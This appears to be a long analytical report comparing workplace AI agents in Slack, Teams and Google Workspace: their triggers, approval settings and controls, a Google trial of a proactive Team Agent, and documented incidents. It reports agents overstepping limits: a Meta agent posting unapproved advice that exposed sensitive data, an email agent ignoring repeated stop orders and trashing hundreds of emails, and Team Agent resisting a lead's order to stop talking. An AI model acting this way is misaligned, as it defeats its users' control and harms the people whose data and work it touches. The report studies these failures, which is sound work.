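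| The administrator had configured the agent itself | That configuration still applied |
| The general switch was off, and nobody had configured the agent itself | The agent became allowed |
| Some employees had already installed the agent | Those employees kept it |

In the case shown in the second row, a company that had turned off Microsoft's apps would have found the agents available by mid-July without anyone there deciding to allow them. It could reasonably have thought that turning off the apps blocked the agents too. Microsoft (2026) warned about this in its notice to administrators, but only in a list of recommendations under the statement that no action was required. The notice expired on 25 August, so an administrator who missed it should check the new page.

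An allowed agent wasn't necessarily already posting. The notice doesn't explain what Channel Agent or Facilitator does without being asked, or whether people in a channel can silence it. Microsoft answered yes to the standard question of whether users can turn the feature off themselves, but its explanation describes only what administrators can do. A company can learn more by adding Channel Agent to a test channel, posting ordinary messages and seeing which ones it answers.

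### What Agent 365 adds

Agent 365 gives a company a registry of its agents, with each one's origin, owner and tools. Microsoft's November update also extends Entra identities to agents built on other companies' platforms, including those of Google, Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic. Administrators can then apply the company's sign-in rules to these agents, assess their risk and revoke their access. Microsoft also announced controls for agents that run on employees' computers. These controls let a security team restrict an agent without cutting off the employee's own access, which was difficult in the Scout preview because the agent borrowed the employee's identity.

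Microsoft notes that the registry's capabilities vary by platform. The Anthropic product it names is Claude Managed Agents, which is separate from Claude Tag. A company that uses Claude Tag in Slack therefore can't assume that the agent will appear in the registry, or that an administrator could block it from there.

By 17 November, companies had registered more than 50 million agents. That number reflects how widely companies use the registry, but it doesn't measure how closely anyone watches the agents in it. If Priya's Autopilot is registered and has permission to post in a channel of 1,500 people, it can post something useless or embarrassing there under its own name without breaking any access rule. Registration helps the company identify the agent and its owner afterward. To prevent the post, someone would have to deny the agent permission to post in that channel or require approval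 first.

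## How the controls compare across providers

Slackbot acts on requests and schedules. Google's automations start in response to events their owner specified. Adapt's agent, which answers questions from business data, decides for itself when to reply, but only after someone in the channel has chosen what it should respond to.

### Slackbot

Slackbot is Slack's built-in agent. An employee can question it privately or tag it into a channel. According to Salesforce's *Bring AI to every employee, without the token meter*, Slackbot can also run a skill, a saved set of instructions, on a schedule. Slack doesn't describe Slackbot as reading a channel and joining in uninvited, so it appears to act unprompted only on a schedule.

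Slack promises that Slackbot will "only surface what you have access to". That rule is clear in a private conversation, but in a channel, the person asking and the people reading may have access to different information. Suppose Priya belongs to a private channel about a pricing dispute, and she tags Slackbot in a public channel to ask why a customer left. An answer that drew on the private channel could reveal the dispute to colleagues who don't have access to it. Slack describes a tagged Slackbot as drawing on "every public channel you have access to", which suggests that it leaves private channels out of such answers, but Slack doesn't state this as a limit.

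Slack's *Agent design*, a guide for companies that build agents for its platform, advises that an agent shouldn't use anything "the invoking user" couldn't open. This advice doesn't cover actions that nobody requested. The guide describes patterns for "ambient agents" as "still being defined", although Claude Tag and Adapt already work as ambient agents in Slack.

Slack also claims that every action gets human approval, "so nothing runs without your say". Its help page on Slackbot describes only one confirmation, a button the user must press before Slackbot edits a shared canvas (Slack's name for a document). A scheduled skill can run while its owner is asleep, so approval may sometimes mean only that the owner agreed to the schedule. A company can check by scheduling a skill that makes a harmless change and seeing whether Slack asks for approval before the change is made.

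### Google's flows and minis

Google's Workspace Studio lets employees build automations, called flows, without writing code. A flow begins with a "starter", an event that its owner chose. eWEEK's *Google Advances AI Agents With Workplace Studio Launch* describes a flow that starts when an email arrives. If the email contains a question for the owner, the flow labels it and alerts the owner in Google Chat. A model judges whether there is a question, but the owner decided what it should look for and what happens next.

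When Studio launched, a flow could draft an email but not send one. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced on 17 August that flows could now act on their own, and announced new controls for them. A new flow runs under its owner's identity but with only the permissions it needs. By default, its actions appear under the flow's name with the owner's details attached, so a colleague who gets an odd email can see that a flow sent it and who owns the flow. Since September, according to Google (2026), flows can also post replies in chosen Chat spaces and threads.

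At launch, most of these protections covered only newly created flows. This limit applied to the dashboard where administrators can suspend flows or withdraw their access, so an administrator tracing a bad email might not have found an older flow there.

Google's newer product is the Gemini agent. In October, *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) described it as a private preview for enterprise customers. Google began rolling it out globally on 9 December and introduced "minis", specialized agents that employees create by describing them. *Gemini can now build its own mini agents* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that minis were still in private preview, with personal minis first and team minis due over the following weeks.

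A personal mini uses its owner's credentials. According to VentureBeat's *Google launches its Gemini Agent for Workspace* (2026), it interacts only with its owner and can't send anything outside the company without explicit approval. A team mini has its own identity, email address, calendar and files, and starts with no access to anyone's private data. Colleagues can tag it in Chat or in a document comment.

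It is unclear whether a team mini can also respond when nobody tags it. Wheatley (2026), in *Google unleashes Gemini agent to transform the way people get work done*, reported that the Gemini agent can do many tasks "proactively", but that word could describe tasks that run on a schedule. The accounts also differ on whether approval is mandatory. Gangwar wrote that minis require approval before sensitive actions, while Wheatley wrote that security teams can set up such checkpoints, which would make approval the administrator's choice.

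### Adapt's written policies

Adapt's agent has three modes in Slack, according to the July 2026 version of Adapt's *Slack App*. By default, it responds only when someone mentions it. In "Always respond" mode, it answers every message. In "Smart" mode, it follows a policy that someone writes in plain English, such as responding to bug reports but skipping casual chatter. People can set the mode for a channel or a single thread, and the thread's setting takes precedence.

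In *Proactive agent mode in Slack*, Adapt's Matthew Wang explains that a fast "judge model" compares each new message and the surrounding conversation with the policy, then decides whether the agent should respond. This trigger is discretionary but narrower than Claude Tag's, because a person has said which kinds of message matter. The judge model also differs from the classifier Anthropic abandoned, which looked at each message by itself.

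When someone adds Adapt to a channel, it reads recent messages and posts up to three suggested trigger rules, each with an Enable button that anyone in the channel can press, according to Miyahara's *Suggested trigger rules when Adapt joins a channel*. Enabled rules accumulate, so three colleagues who each enable one could end up with a much busier agent than any of them wanted.

Separate rules limit what Adapt can do in connected services. Only owners and administrators can write these rules, and Adapt enforces them on every action the agent takes. In one of Adapt's examples, only the engineering team can write to the company's code repositories.

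### The designs side by side

The table describes the products as of early December 2026. Where the latest available description is older, the first column gives its date.

| Agent | What can start an action | Default state | Who can change it | Whose identity and permissions apply | Do write actions need approval? | How memory is separated | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag | Request, schedule, event or its own judgment | On and replying unprompted; off where guests or other companies are present | Channel members, unless an administrator locks the setting | Its own accounts, with the channel's access | A permission checker usually decides, not a person | By channel, plus general notes shared across the workspace | Make it mention-only, remove it or switch it off; disable routines separately |
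| OpenAI workspace agents (November) | Request, schedule, another program or an untagged Slack message | At launch, off on Enterprise and on for Business; in no channel until the owner connects it | Administrator for access; owner for channel behaviour | In Slack, one shared login, which may be an employee's | Yes in connected apps, unless the builder waives it; channel replies are probably exempt | By person in ChatGPT, by channel in Slack | Owner changes the setup, or administrator suspends the agent |
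| Microsoft Scout (June preview) | Request, timed check or a condition the employee wrote | Off | Administrator for access; employee for approvals | The employee's | Yes for sensitive actions, unless the employee waives it | Serves one employee; details unclear | Administrator withdraws access |
| Microsoft Autopilot (November preview) | Its own judgment, guided by its owner's goal | Limited to early-access customers | Administrator for access and auto-approval; owner for the goal | Its own identity; use of the owner's access is unclear | Depends on auto-approval, whose default is unclear | Serves one employee; details unclear | Administrator revokes its access |
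| Slackbot | Request or schedule | On for all members | Administrator | The permissions of the person asking | Slack claims so for every action, but details only canvas edits | Past conversations belong to one person; unclear in channels | Stop button, or administrator restricts access |
| Google Studio flows (September) | A starter the owner chose | Starters and steps on; Studio itself depends on the company's release preference | Administrator for allowed steps; owner for the flow | The owner's identity, with reduced permissions for new flows | Administrator can require it for sharing outside the company | Unclear | Administrator suspends flows or withdraws access |
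| Google minis (preview) | Request or mention; its own judgment unclear | Limited to the private preview | Administrator for access; creator for the task | Personal: the owner's. Team: its own | For sensitive actions, though perhaps only if an administrator requires it | Unclear for team minis | Administrator turns off agent access |
| Adapt (July) | Request, schedule or a message that fits the channel's policy | Mention-only | Anyone in the channel for replies; administrator for access | Queries use only services the asker can access | No general rule in its Slack guide | Reply rules by channel or thread; memory unclear | Return it to mention-only, block the channel or remove it |

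By default, Google's Workspace Studio follows each company's preference for new products (Google, 2025), but its individual starters and steps are available unless an administrator disables them (Google, *More granular admin controls for Workspace Studio steps and starters*, 2026). For the minis, KBY Technologies' *Gemini Agent for Google Workspace* reports that administrators can turn off agent access but that the setting has limits.

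### Who decides how quiet a channel is

Claude Tag and Adapt can both reply to untagged messages. Claude Tag does this by default, so a team that wants it to be quiet has to find the setting and change it. Adapt does it only if the team asks for it.

Claude's default is harder to reverse across a company. According to Anthropic, each channel has its own setting for unprompted replies, and no single setting covers the workspace or the organization. A company with 200 channels that wants Claude to answer only when mentioned must change 200 settings. Its administrators can turn Claude off everywhere at once, but then it won't answer requests either.

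Giving channel members control makes sense because the agent interrupts them. An administrator who never reads the channel can't easily tell whether the agent's replies are useful, and neither can an OpenAI agent's owner who has moved to another team. But members may not know what the agent can access, and they may not be responsible for its mistakes.

It's probably best to let anyone make an agent less active but let fewer people make it more active. Anthropic's lock doesn't allow this, because it blocks changes in both directions. Once an administrator uses it, ordinary members can't make the channel mention-only, though a channel's manager still can. Adapt has the opposite weakness, since anyone can enable a rule that affects everyone.

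Claude also adjusts its own behaviour. It records in the channel's memory whether people act on its unprompted replies or ignore them, and replies less where they ignore them. It stops reading a channel after ten days in which nobody mentions it and it posts nothing. These adjustments help in channels where nobody wants the agent, but they may not help people who are quietly annoyed in a channel where one colleague keeps using it.

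### Limits on speaking and limits on acting

A mention-only setting limits when an agent speaks, but not what it can do once someone mentions it. Giving the agent a read-only login restricts the changes it can make, though it doesn't restrict what the agent can post.

Adapt most clearly separates controls on replies from controls on actions. A channel policy governs replies, and administrators set rules for connected services. Google's controls for flows almost all limit actions. Administrators can disable particular steps, require confirmation before data leaves the company, and on some plans block a flow because of the data it used. OpenAI and Microsoft also focus mostly on approvals and permissions.

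Slack advises developers to require explicit confirmation before an agent creates, sends or deletes content, but warns that asking for confirmation every time teaches people to click without reading. For posts, it recommends making them less disruptive instead, by replying in threads and combining five updates into one message. These are only recommendations, so a company still has to check what a particular agent does.

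### One complaint, one refund email

Suppose a customer complains that a company charged them twice for one order. Devon pastes the complaint into a channel that the support and finance teams share, but doesn't tag an agent or ask anyone to act. The useful response is an email to the customer confirming a refund.

| Agent | With default settings | After someone sets it up for complaints | What remains unclear |
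|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag | Usually stays silent, but may answer briefly or offer to help | Works on the complaint in a thread | Whether a person must approve an email from a shared account |
| OpenAI workspace agent | Silent, because nobody has connected one | Replies in the channel and asks before emailing | Who receives the approval request |
| Microsoft Scout | Off | Asks before emailing, or skips the email during a timed check | Whether the employee finds out about a skipped email |
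| Microsoft Autopilot | Absent until an employee has one | Probably drafts a reply for its owner | Whether it can send the email without asking |
| Slackbot | Silent | Drafts the email when someone tags it | Whether it asks again before sending |
| Google Studio flow | Silent, because nobody has built one | Sends the email, or asks if an administrator requires confirmation | Whether confirmation is on by default |
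| Google team mini | Absent outside the preview | Responds to a mention and probably asks before emailing | Whether it can respond without a mention |
| Adapt | Silent | Drafts a reply for a person to review | Whether it could send the email if told to |

With Claude Tag, the most likely useful outcome is that Claude shows Devon a private card offering to write to the customer. If he accepts, Anthropic treats the proposal as his request, so Claude could then use his own connected email account, which is protected by an approval prompt. If Claude uses a shared account instead, the permission checker may be the only thing that reviews the email before it goes out.

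How the complaint reaches the channel also matters. If a support system posts it, Claude reads it only as context and doesn't reply unless the post mentions Claude. Adapt apparently does respond to posts from software, since one use Adapt suggests is researching each new customer when a sign-up notice appears. If the customer posts the complaint directly, in a Slack channel shared between the two companies, Claude is off by default and Adapt doesn't suggest any rules. Neither Miyahara nor Adapt's Slack guide explains whether someone could still write a rule for such a channel. If they could, the customer would be able to see a draft posted in the thread before a colleague could review it.

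An agent should usually ask before sending an email like this. On the numbers used earlier, an agent that can ask should send a customer email by itself only if it is about 95% sure that the email is wanted, and this one also commits the company to paying. Blocking the agent from the payment system wouldn't be enough, because an email can promise a refund without moving any money. The company would need to restrict or review the email itself. The reviewer would have to check that the customer paid twice, because someone who reads only the draft won't notice if the complaint is dishonest.

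### What the settings can't tell a buyer

None of these controls shows how often an agent will promise a refund to the wrong person or interrupt a conversation for no reason. Anthropic's "roughly 30% better" figure for Claude Tag has no published baseline. Adapt acknowledges that an overly sensitive trigger could spam a channel and reports that its agent decides in milliseconds, but its account gives no error rate.

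Buyers can't use independent tests such as the one by Pei and colleagues to rank these products, because the tests measure models, and the products add their own instructions, memory and checks. Google's customers can run the Gemini agent on Claude Opus 5.5, which came second in that test, but Google optimized the agent for a different model, Gemini 4 Neon.

A short trial may not produce a ranking either. In the earlier channel, where 980 of 1,000 messages need no response, an agent with a 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 49 times, and one with a 4% rate about 39 times. If a company tried them on separate sets of messages, chance would typically shift the difference between the two counts by about nine. Each set would also contain only 20 messages that deserved a response, so one agent might catch 18 and the other 16 without being reliably better. Such a trial can identify an agent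 that interrupts constantly, but choosing between two fairly good ones would take many more messages.

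## Google's five-month trial of a proactive agent in its own teams

Qadri and colleagues studied how people at Google reacted when an agent started commenting on their work. More than 20 teams of researchers, product staff and support staff worked with the agent, called Team Agent, over five months.

Google designed Team Agent to take a lot of initiative, partly to find out which kinds of unprompted help teams would accept. It had its own account and worked in each team's chats, documents, code and bug tracker. It could also message people privately and react to posts with emoji. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate.

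People and the agent produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, including over 11,000 responses from the agent. If 20 teams had used the agent for the whole five months, each would have received about five responses per working day. Qadri and colleagues don't report how many of those responses were unprompted or how many were useful.

| Control | Who decided | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
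| Consent form | Every team member, before the agent joined | Whether the team had the agent at all |
| File and bug-tracker access | A team administrator set the default, and members could adjust access to files | What the agent could open |
| Allow list for direct messages | The team | Whom the agent could message first |
| #NoAgent tag | The team | Whether the agent could read a particular message, document or bug |
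| Separation of private conversations | The developers, for every team | Whether the agent could use in the group what someone had told it privately |
| Removal from the chat | The team | The agent's presence in that chat |

None of these controls required a person to approve the agent's posts before they appeared. Qadri and colleagues don't say whether software enforced the #NoAgent tag or whether it depended on the model following it.

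### Who the researchers interviewed

The evidence comes from interviews that three of the researchers held with 17 employees on 11 of the teams in June and July 2026. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers, and eight had used Team Agent for a month or less. The researchers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of it, so the number of complaints doesn't indicate how common each problem was.

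The study also relied on what people remembered. It didn't measure changes in behaviour or compare teams with and without the agent, so it can't show that the agent saved time or changed how much colleagues talked. All the participants worked for one technology company, where employees are keener than most to experiment with AI and may be more forgiving of it.

Some of Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper. They saw only anonymized quotes and the researchers' findings, and had no part in choosing participants or analysing the interviews, although they reviewed the finished paper. The paper describes failures frankly, so their involvement probably didn't soften it much. But readers have to rely on the developers' description of how the controls worked.

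### Old drafts, a vice president and an unfinished poster

One team arrived in the morning to a batch of notifications about comments that Team Agent had left on its documents. The agent had compared different versions and marked the differences as errors. Suppose a design note from March sets a 30-day retention period for customer logs and a later one sets 90 days. A colleague who had followed the discussion would know the team had changed its mind, but an agent that treats both notes as current would flag a contradiction. The notifications led developers to stop work and check the comments, which one participant said "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning".

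Team Agent did its work while people were away from their desks, which didn't help in this trial, although people often like that arrangement. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 students and professionals to judge written scenarios. They were willing to accept help prepared overnight in 97.8% of cases, even though it needed correcting the next morning, but accepted correct help that competed with their current work in only 26.7%. The overnight help in those scenarios gave people a head start, whereas Team Agent left comments about false errors that the teams had to clear.

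Mistakes in documents were also hard to reverse because, when Team Agent made a chain of edits, people had no easy way to pick out its changes and undo them. Qadri and colleagues attribute this to editing software built for changes made by people who can explain them.

On another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. It treated the vice president's place in the organization as a sign of involvement in the daily work. An executive's name may well appear throughout a team's documents and chats, but employees know without being told that a vice president doesn't sort bugs. The bug tracker allowed the tags, and no permission recorded this unwritten rule.

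Similarly, Team Agent shared a link to an unfinished poster after a colleague asked how it was going. The link was relevant, but nobody had recorded that the poster's owner wanted to choose when to show it.

The #NoAgent tag could have prevented this, but only if the owner had foreseen the problem. Because the tag blocked all reading, it would also have stopped the agent from helping with the poster. None of the controls allowed the agent to read a file but not share it.

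A more detailed permission system would still depend on somebody knowing which information should be shared. One participant said that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell what to share widely and what to keep within the team.

### Using a confidence without repeating it

The developers kept everything people told Team Agent in private conversations out of its context in the group. This protected people's confidences, but some participants found that it also made the agent less useful.

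Suppose Priya privately tells the agent that she may leave the project next month. Under the rule, the agent can't use this in the team chat, so it might keep suggesting her as the owner of work due in two months. A good program manager would quietly suggest someone else. One participant made this comparison, describing things they would want a program manager to know and act on but not share with the team.

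Software can easily keep a fact from the group, but letting the agent use the fact without revealing it is much harder. Even if the agent never mentioned Priya's plans, colleagues might guess them once it stopped suggesting her for anything.

Some teams had the opposite problem, because they ran one instance of Team Agent with shared memory across several chats. These could include a room for team leads, one for the whole team and a forum for several teams. One participant worried that the agent would carry what it had learned in a space of 20 people into one of 1,500. Qadri and colleagues give no example of this happening, but the fear led people to move sensitive conversations about hiring to side channels where the agent couldn't see them.

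### Direct messages that nobody remembered accepting

Team Agent was designed to start private conversations only with people on the allow list, who were supposed to have agreed to this. But one participant didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to "being DM'd by it".

Qadri and colleagues point to the team administrator's role in explaining the list and filling it in. An administrator might have added the whole team at once, or people might have agreed to something they barely read. The interviews don't show which happened. Either way, the software could have worked as intended, because it could check only whether a name was on the list, not whether that person knew what they had accepted.

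The decision to have the agent at all raised the same difficulty. Every member signed a consent form, but it is hard to refuse an agent that the rest of the team wants, so a signature may show only that someone didn't object. One participant described Team Agent as "thrust upon us" and then judged everything it did more harshly. Participants who saw the trial as their own team's experiment forgave far more, and one compared the agent to a puppy that they didn't trust yet but enjoyed having around.

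Some of the agent's private messages were about people's tone. In one case, the agent took a sarcastic joke in the team chat seriously and privately objected to the language and the mood. The developers had built in this kind of coaching to encourage healthy communication. The agent could detect how many messages people sent and how quickly they replied, but it often missed what the messages meant to colleagues who knew one another.

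A similar message delighted a different team. An engineering lead told Team Agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking, and it privately asked the lead to give such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot. But the exchange is less encouraging for someone trying to control an agent, since the lead gave a plain order to stop and received a complaint about how it was given. Qadri and colleagues don't report whether the agent then posted less.

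After the agent agreed to respond less, another participant couldn't see where, or whether, it had stored the instruction.

### Speaking freely and helping one another

Several participants felt that Team Agent was watching them. One said it was like "big brother", and another felt they had to stay positive all the time in case the agent complained. According to Qadri and colleagues, it gathered and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did, though rules on employee monitoring may treat such systems differently. Unlike the email and chat systems, Team Agent showed people it was reading by answering them and criticizing their tone.

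One participant had tried to build a chat where colleagues could be candid and felt the agent undermined this. Another suspected the team was using its chat less, and some people retreated to private chats without the agent. If many people do this, the agent will have worse information because it can't read the difficult discussions, and newcomers to the team could miss them too. The researchers didn't study whether people wrote less after Team Agent arrived, though the chat logs could have shown this.

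The agent also made some colleagues less likely to help. When something goes wrong, people ask for attention in chat, and others often add an emoji to show that they have seen the message or are dealing with it. Team Agent reacted to messages too. One participant said that colleagues then stayed silent because they assumed someone was handling the problem, when "it's the agent and they're not helping me at all".

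This makes a reaction more harmful than it looks. In the earlier example, a reply that someone needs is worth four units, and an unneeded reply does a small team one unit of harm. If an emoji from the agent makes a colleague 25 percentage points less likely to give a needed answer, the person who asked loses one unit on average, which equals the harm from an unneeded reply. Almost nobody would notice the cause, because the person who asked sees only that no one replied.

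Experimental evidence suggests that an AI participant can weaken contact between people, though not necessarily in this way. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes a study at the University of California, Irvine, in which students discussed a mountain rescue in a shared chat for about 18 minutes. In 16 of the 33 groups, one of the three members was an AI model. It wrote more than anyone else and contributed the least new information, while the two students responded less to each other and felt a weaker sense of belonging. The groups with an AI also had one fewer person, which could account for part of the difference.

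Having an AI assistant may also lead people to ask one another for less help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group saw more people in person, and participants described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. That experiment concerned personal assistants that people choose to ask in everyday life. In the Google case, the person did ask colleagues, but the agent's reaction seems to have discouraged those colleagues from answering.

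### What Team Agent did well

The participant who described the lost morning also called Team Agent a "lifesaver". People relied on it to handle administrative tasks, keep track of changing projects and notice connections between them.

In one case, an employee posted a design document in chat, where it was soon buried. A month later, a technical lead asked Team Agent to suggest a good design document. It found the buried document, and the lead approved it. Team Agent was responding to a direct request, so an agent that speaks only when someone mentions it could have done the same, provided it could search the chat.

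The obscure bug is better evidence for unprompted action. One participant said Team Agent had found it by following a path no human would have tried. An agent can search in unlikely places because little is lost if it finds nothing, and nobody could have asked it to investigate a fault that nobody suspected. Qadri and colleagues don't say how serious the bug was. The same participant complained that Team Agent had cluttered documents with comments after misdiagnosing situations. A team might benefit from such searches and avoid most of the clutter by having the agent send its results to one person, who decides which deserve a comment.

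Another participant was pleased when the agent privately pointed out that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and also appreciated its suggestion to turn a long chat exchange into a meeting. But when the agent made a similar suggestion during a lively debate on another team, a participant found it irritating because people were simply adding points of view and wanted to continue in the chat. A third person noted that such an offer is awkward because someone then has to decline a meeting with a colleague when neither of them wanted one.

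Both exchanges probably looked alike to the agent, with many messages and more than one opinion, although one team was stuck and the other was enjoying itself. The agent's greatest successes and worst mistakes therefore came from the same freedom to act, and removing that freedom entirely would have prevented both.

### Student teams over five weeks

The Google researchers interviewed people at only one point in time. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 undergraduates in 17 teams as they worked with an agent once a week. The agent joined chats of about ten minutes and wrote roughly 30% of the turns. Separate software determined when it spoke, for example when a group agreed too quickly or somebody fell silent.

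Nine teams had an agent that challenged their ideas, and the other eight had one that encouraged quiet members but was not allowed to propose solutions. Students rated the supportive agent less helpful in every session that the researchers analysed, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet teams with the supportive agent began with lower ratings of their own collaboration and ended with higher ones. A company that judged the agents after one session would have missed this change.

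The supportive agent may not have caused the improvement. The teams that found their agent least helpful tended to improve most, so they may have bonded over putting up with it. Every team had an agent, so the study can't show whether either version was better than having no agent. The analysis covers only four sessions, because a technical fault spoiled one and the researchers excluded another that used a much longer task. They also revised both versions after the first session.

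The students' agent could post in a chat, but it had no shared documents to fill with comments and no vice president to tag, so the study provides little evidence about the most damaging failures at Google. It does show that people's opinions of an agent and of their own teamwork can change in different directions.

### Should an agent earn its autonomy?

Participants at Google often compared Team Agent with a new employee. One said a junior colleague starts with easy tasks and gets more power after doing them well. Another said the agent had "asserted" its space in the chat rather than earned it. Two teams already worked in stages. One gave the agent low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chats, where colleagues could correct its mistakes, and the other confined it to what a participant called a "walled garden".

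Qadri and colleagues build on this to propose "progressive, adaptive autonomy", in which a team first puts tight limits on what an agent may do unprompted, then relaxes them as the agent demonstrates competence. They don't specify what would count as competence, who would judge it or what should follow a serious mistake.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which people approve an agent's actions at first and gradually step back as it performs reliably within set boundaries. Monitoring and the ability to reverse the agent's actions remain in place at every stage.

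The main objection comes from the Google interviews. One participant observed that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, a combination that is rare in one person. An agent might be excellent at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong. A manager can learn something about how a junior engineer will handle a large task from how they handle small ones, because these abilities tend to go together in people, but 20 good bug reports from Team Agent wouldn't have shown whether it could tell a joke from an insult.

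Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, found this unevenness in much newer models. They tested 19 models on eight aspects of teamwork and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. Claude Opus 5.5 passed every test of reporting misconduct and 72% of the tests of taking initiative, but scored only 8% on handling conflict. (The conflict score partly rewards firmness, and the strongest models' deals were often nearly as good for the team as the best possible one.)

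Even two similar tasks can give opposite results. In one, a supplier announces a price rise while a colleague with an approved order is on leave. GPT-6 Astra checked the colleague's work and placed the £18,640 order in time, while Claude Opus 5.5 protected only its own orders. In the other, a colleague's surgery list puts a patient with a latex allergy in the wrong place. Opus checked the list and had the patient moved, while Astra never opened it. Both tasks require looking at a colleague's work without being asked, and both models could do both tasks when they had all the facts. A company that tested either model on only one task could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how it would do on the other.

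One participant at Google suggested that an agent should show it can do requested work well before it acts unprompted. That order is cautious, but the AutoBuddy tests showed that a good record on assigned work is little indication of how well an agent will choose its own. Oh and colleagues found a related gap in their simulations, where Claude Opus 5 was the best model at finding and doing useful work but went exactly as far as the user wanted in only about half of cases.

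A probation period can also be too easy. In earlier tests by Wu and colleagues, three leading models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days and 72% on busy ones. An agent in a small private chat may never face the decisions that matter most in a channel of 1,500 people, such as what to leave unsaid. And if the provider replaces the model during or after the trial, the agent's good record comes from a model the team no longer uses.

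Teams may also reward the wrong behaviour if they promote an agent because people like or trust it. Nixon and colleagues found that students rated an agent more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, so promoting agents based on such ratings could favour talkative ones. One participant at Google trusted Team Agent more because of the sociable persona set for it.

People can also trust an agent too little. Oh and colleagues showed people logs in which an agent had to ask before changing a calendar. When it made one correct change without asking, trust fell sharply. Across such logs, ratings on a five-point scale dropped by an average of 1.86 points when an agent overstepped and rose by only 1.27 when it behaved properly again. The participants were 30 people reading about imaginary weeks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real teams. But their reaction makes sense, because a correct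 result doesn't excuse an agent for ignoring an instruction to ask.

Staging still has a simpler justification: it limits the damage while a team finds out what its agent does badly. If Team Agent had first sent its document comments to one person, its mistakes about old drafts would have wasted some of that person's time instead of disrupting many developers' mornings. This benefit doesn't depend on the agent improving or on anyone predicting its next mistake.

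Teams should therefore extend an agent's autonomy for one kind of action in one place at a time. An agent that files good bug reports for a team could get more freedom to file bugs in that team's tracker, but no right to tag executives or message people about their tone. The team should return the agent to an earlier stage if its model changes or it makes a serious mistake. A company could also set a numerical threshold for advancing to each stage.

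Some participants would reserve certain work for people however well the agent performed. Two thought that feedback on someone's behaviour or career should never come from an agent. Another, a manager, wanted people to keep some responsibilities so that they could get better at them and advance in their careers. A team should therefore decide which kinds of work will always stay with people before it starts giving an agent more responsibility.

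## Documented failures of agents with access to shared or private data

Team Agent's mistakes at Google mostly wasted people's time or embarrassed them. Other agents have exposed private data, deleted it or given it to strangers. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show different faults: one agent did more than it was asked, one lost a rule, several obeyed the wrong people, and one followed instructions hidden in an email.

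These incidents show what can go wrong once an agent is working, but in most of them a person had asked the agent for something, so they aren't direct evidence about agents that decide for themselves when to act. Those agents can have the same access, with fewer people watching.

### An answer that nobody approved

In March 2026, The Information reported that an agent had set off a major security alert at Meta the week before. The report drew on internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed the incident. The sequence was:

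1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze the question.
3. The agent did so, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.
4. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. Employees could then open systems containing sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see.

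The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Both give the severity as Sev 1, the second-highest level on Meta's scale. Most of the coverage relies on The Information's report, so it provides little independent confirmation.

Accounts differ more about the agent's role. Down (2026), in *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*, wrote that the agent "instructed" an engineer, which makes a forum reply sound like an order. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reported Meta's statement that the agent made no technical changes. Meta's spokesperson also noted that a person could have given bad advice. That is true, but if the agent had returned its analysis only to the engineer who requested it, that engineer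 might have spotted the error before anyone acted on it. The advice may not have been the only cause, since Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* notes that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues.

For about two hours, employees could open data that they had no right to see. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

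The engineer directly asked the agent for an analysis, so a setting that makes an agent wait for a mention wouldn't have prevented this. But the engineer hadn't asked it to post anything. An agent that investigates things by itself must also choose between telling one person and publishing the result whenever it finds something.

### A rule that dropped out of the conversation

Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, used an agent built on OpenClaw, the open-source software that Microsoft later used for Scout. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February, Yue described asking it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don’t action until I tell you to". This had worked well in a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent began clearing out emails without asking.

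A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop three times by 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and ended the program. Fortune (2026) reported that she called it a "rookie mistake" to go straight from the small inbox to the real one.

According to LatestLY, the agent later wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". That number is the agent's own estimate. People can usually recover archived or trashed email, so reports that the agent deleted her inbox may overstate the permanent loss.

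The accounts also conflict on the cause. Yue wrote that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which shortens the conversation by summarizing it, and that her instruction was lost. But LatestLY reports that the agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had broken it. The agent's statement is weak evidence, because Yue had by then told it several times to stop, and a model can write a plausible explanation for an earlier action from whatever text is in its context. Yue's account is more likely, although she inferred the cause and published no log of what the summary contained.

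Compaction happens because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the user's instructions, the conversation and the results of every search, and a few thousand emails can fill it. When it is nearly full, the software has a model summarize the work so far and replaces the original conversation with the summary. If the summary records the task but leaves out a condition, that condition is no longer in the context window.

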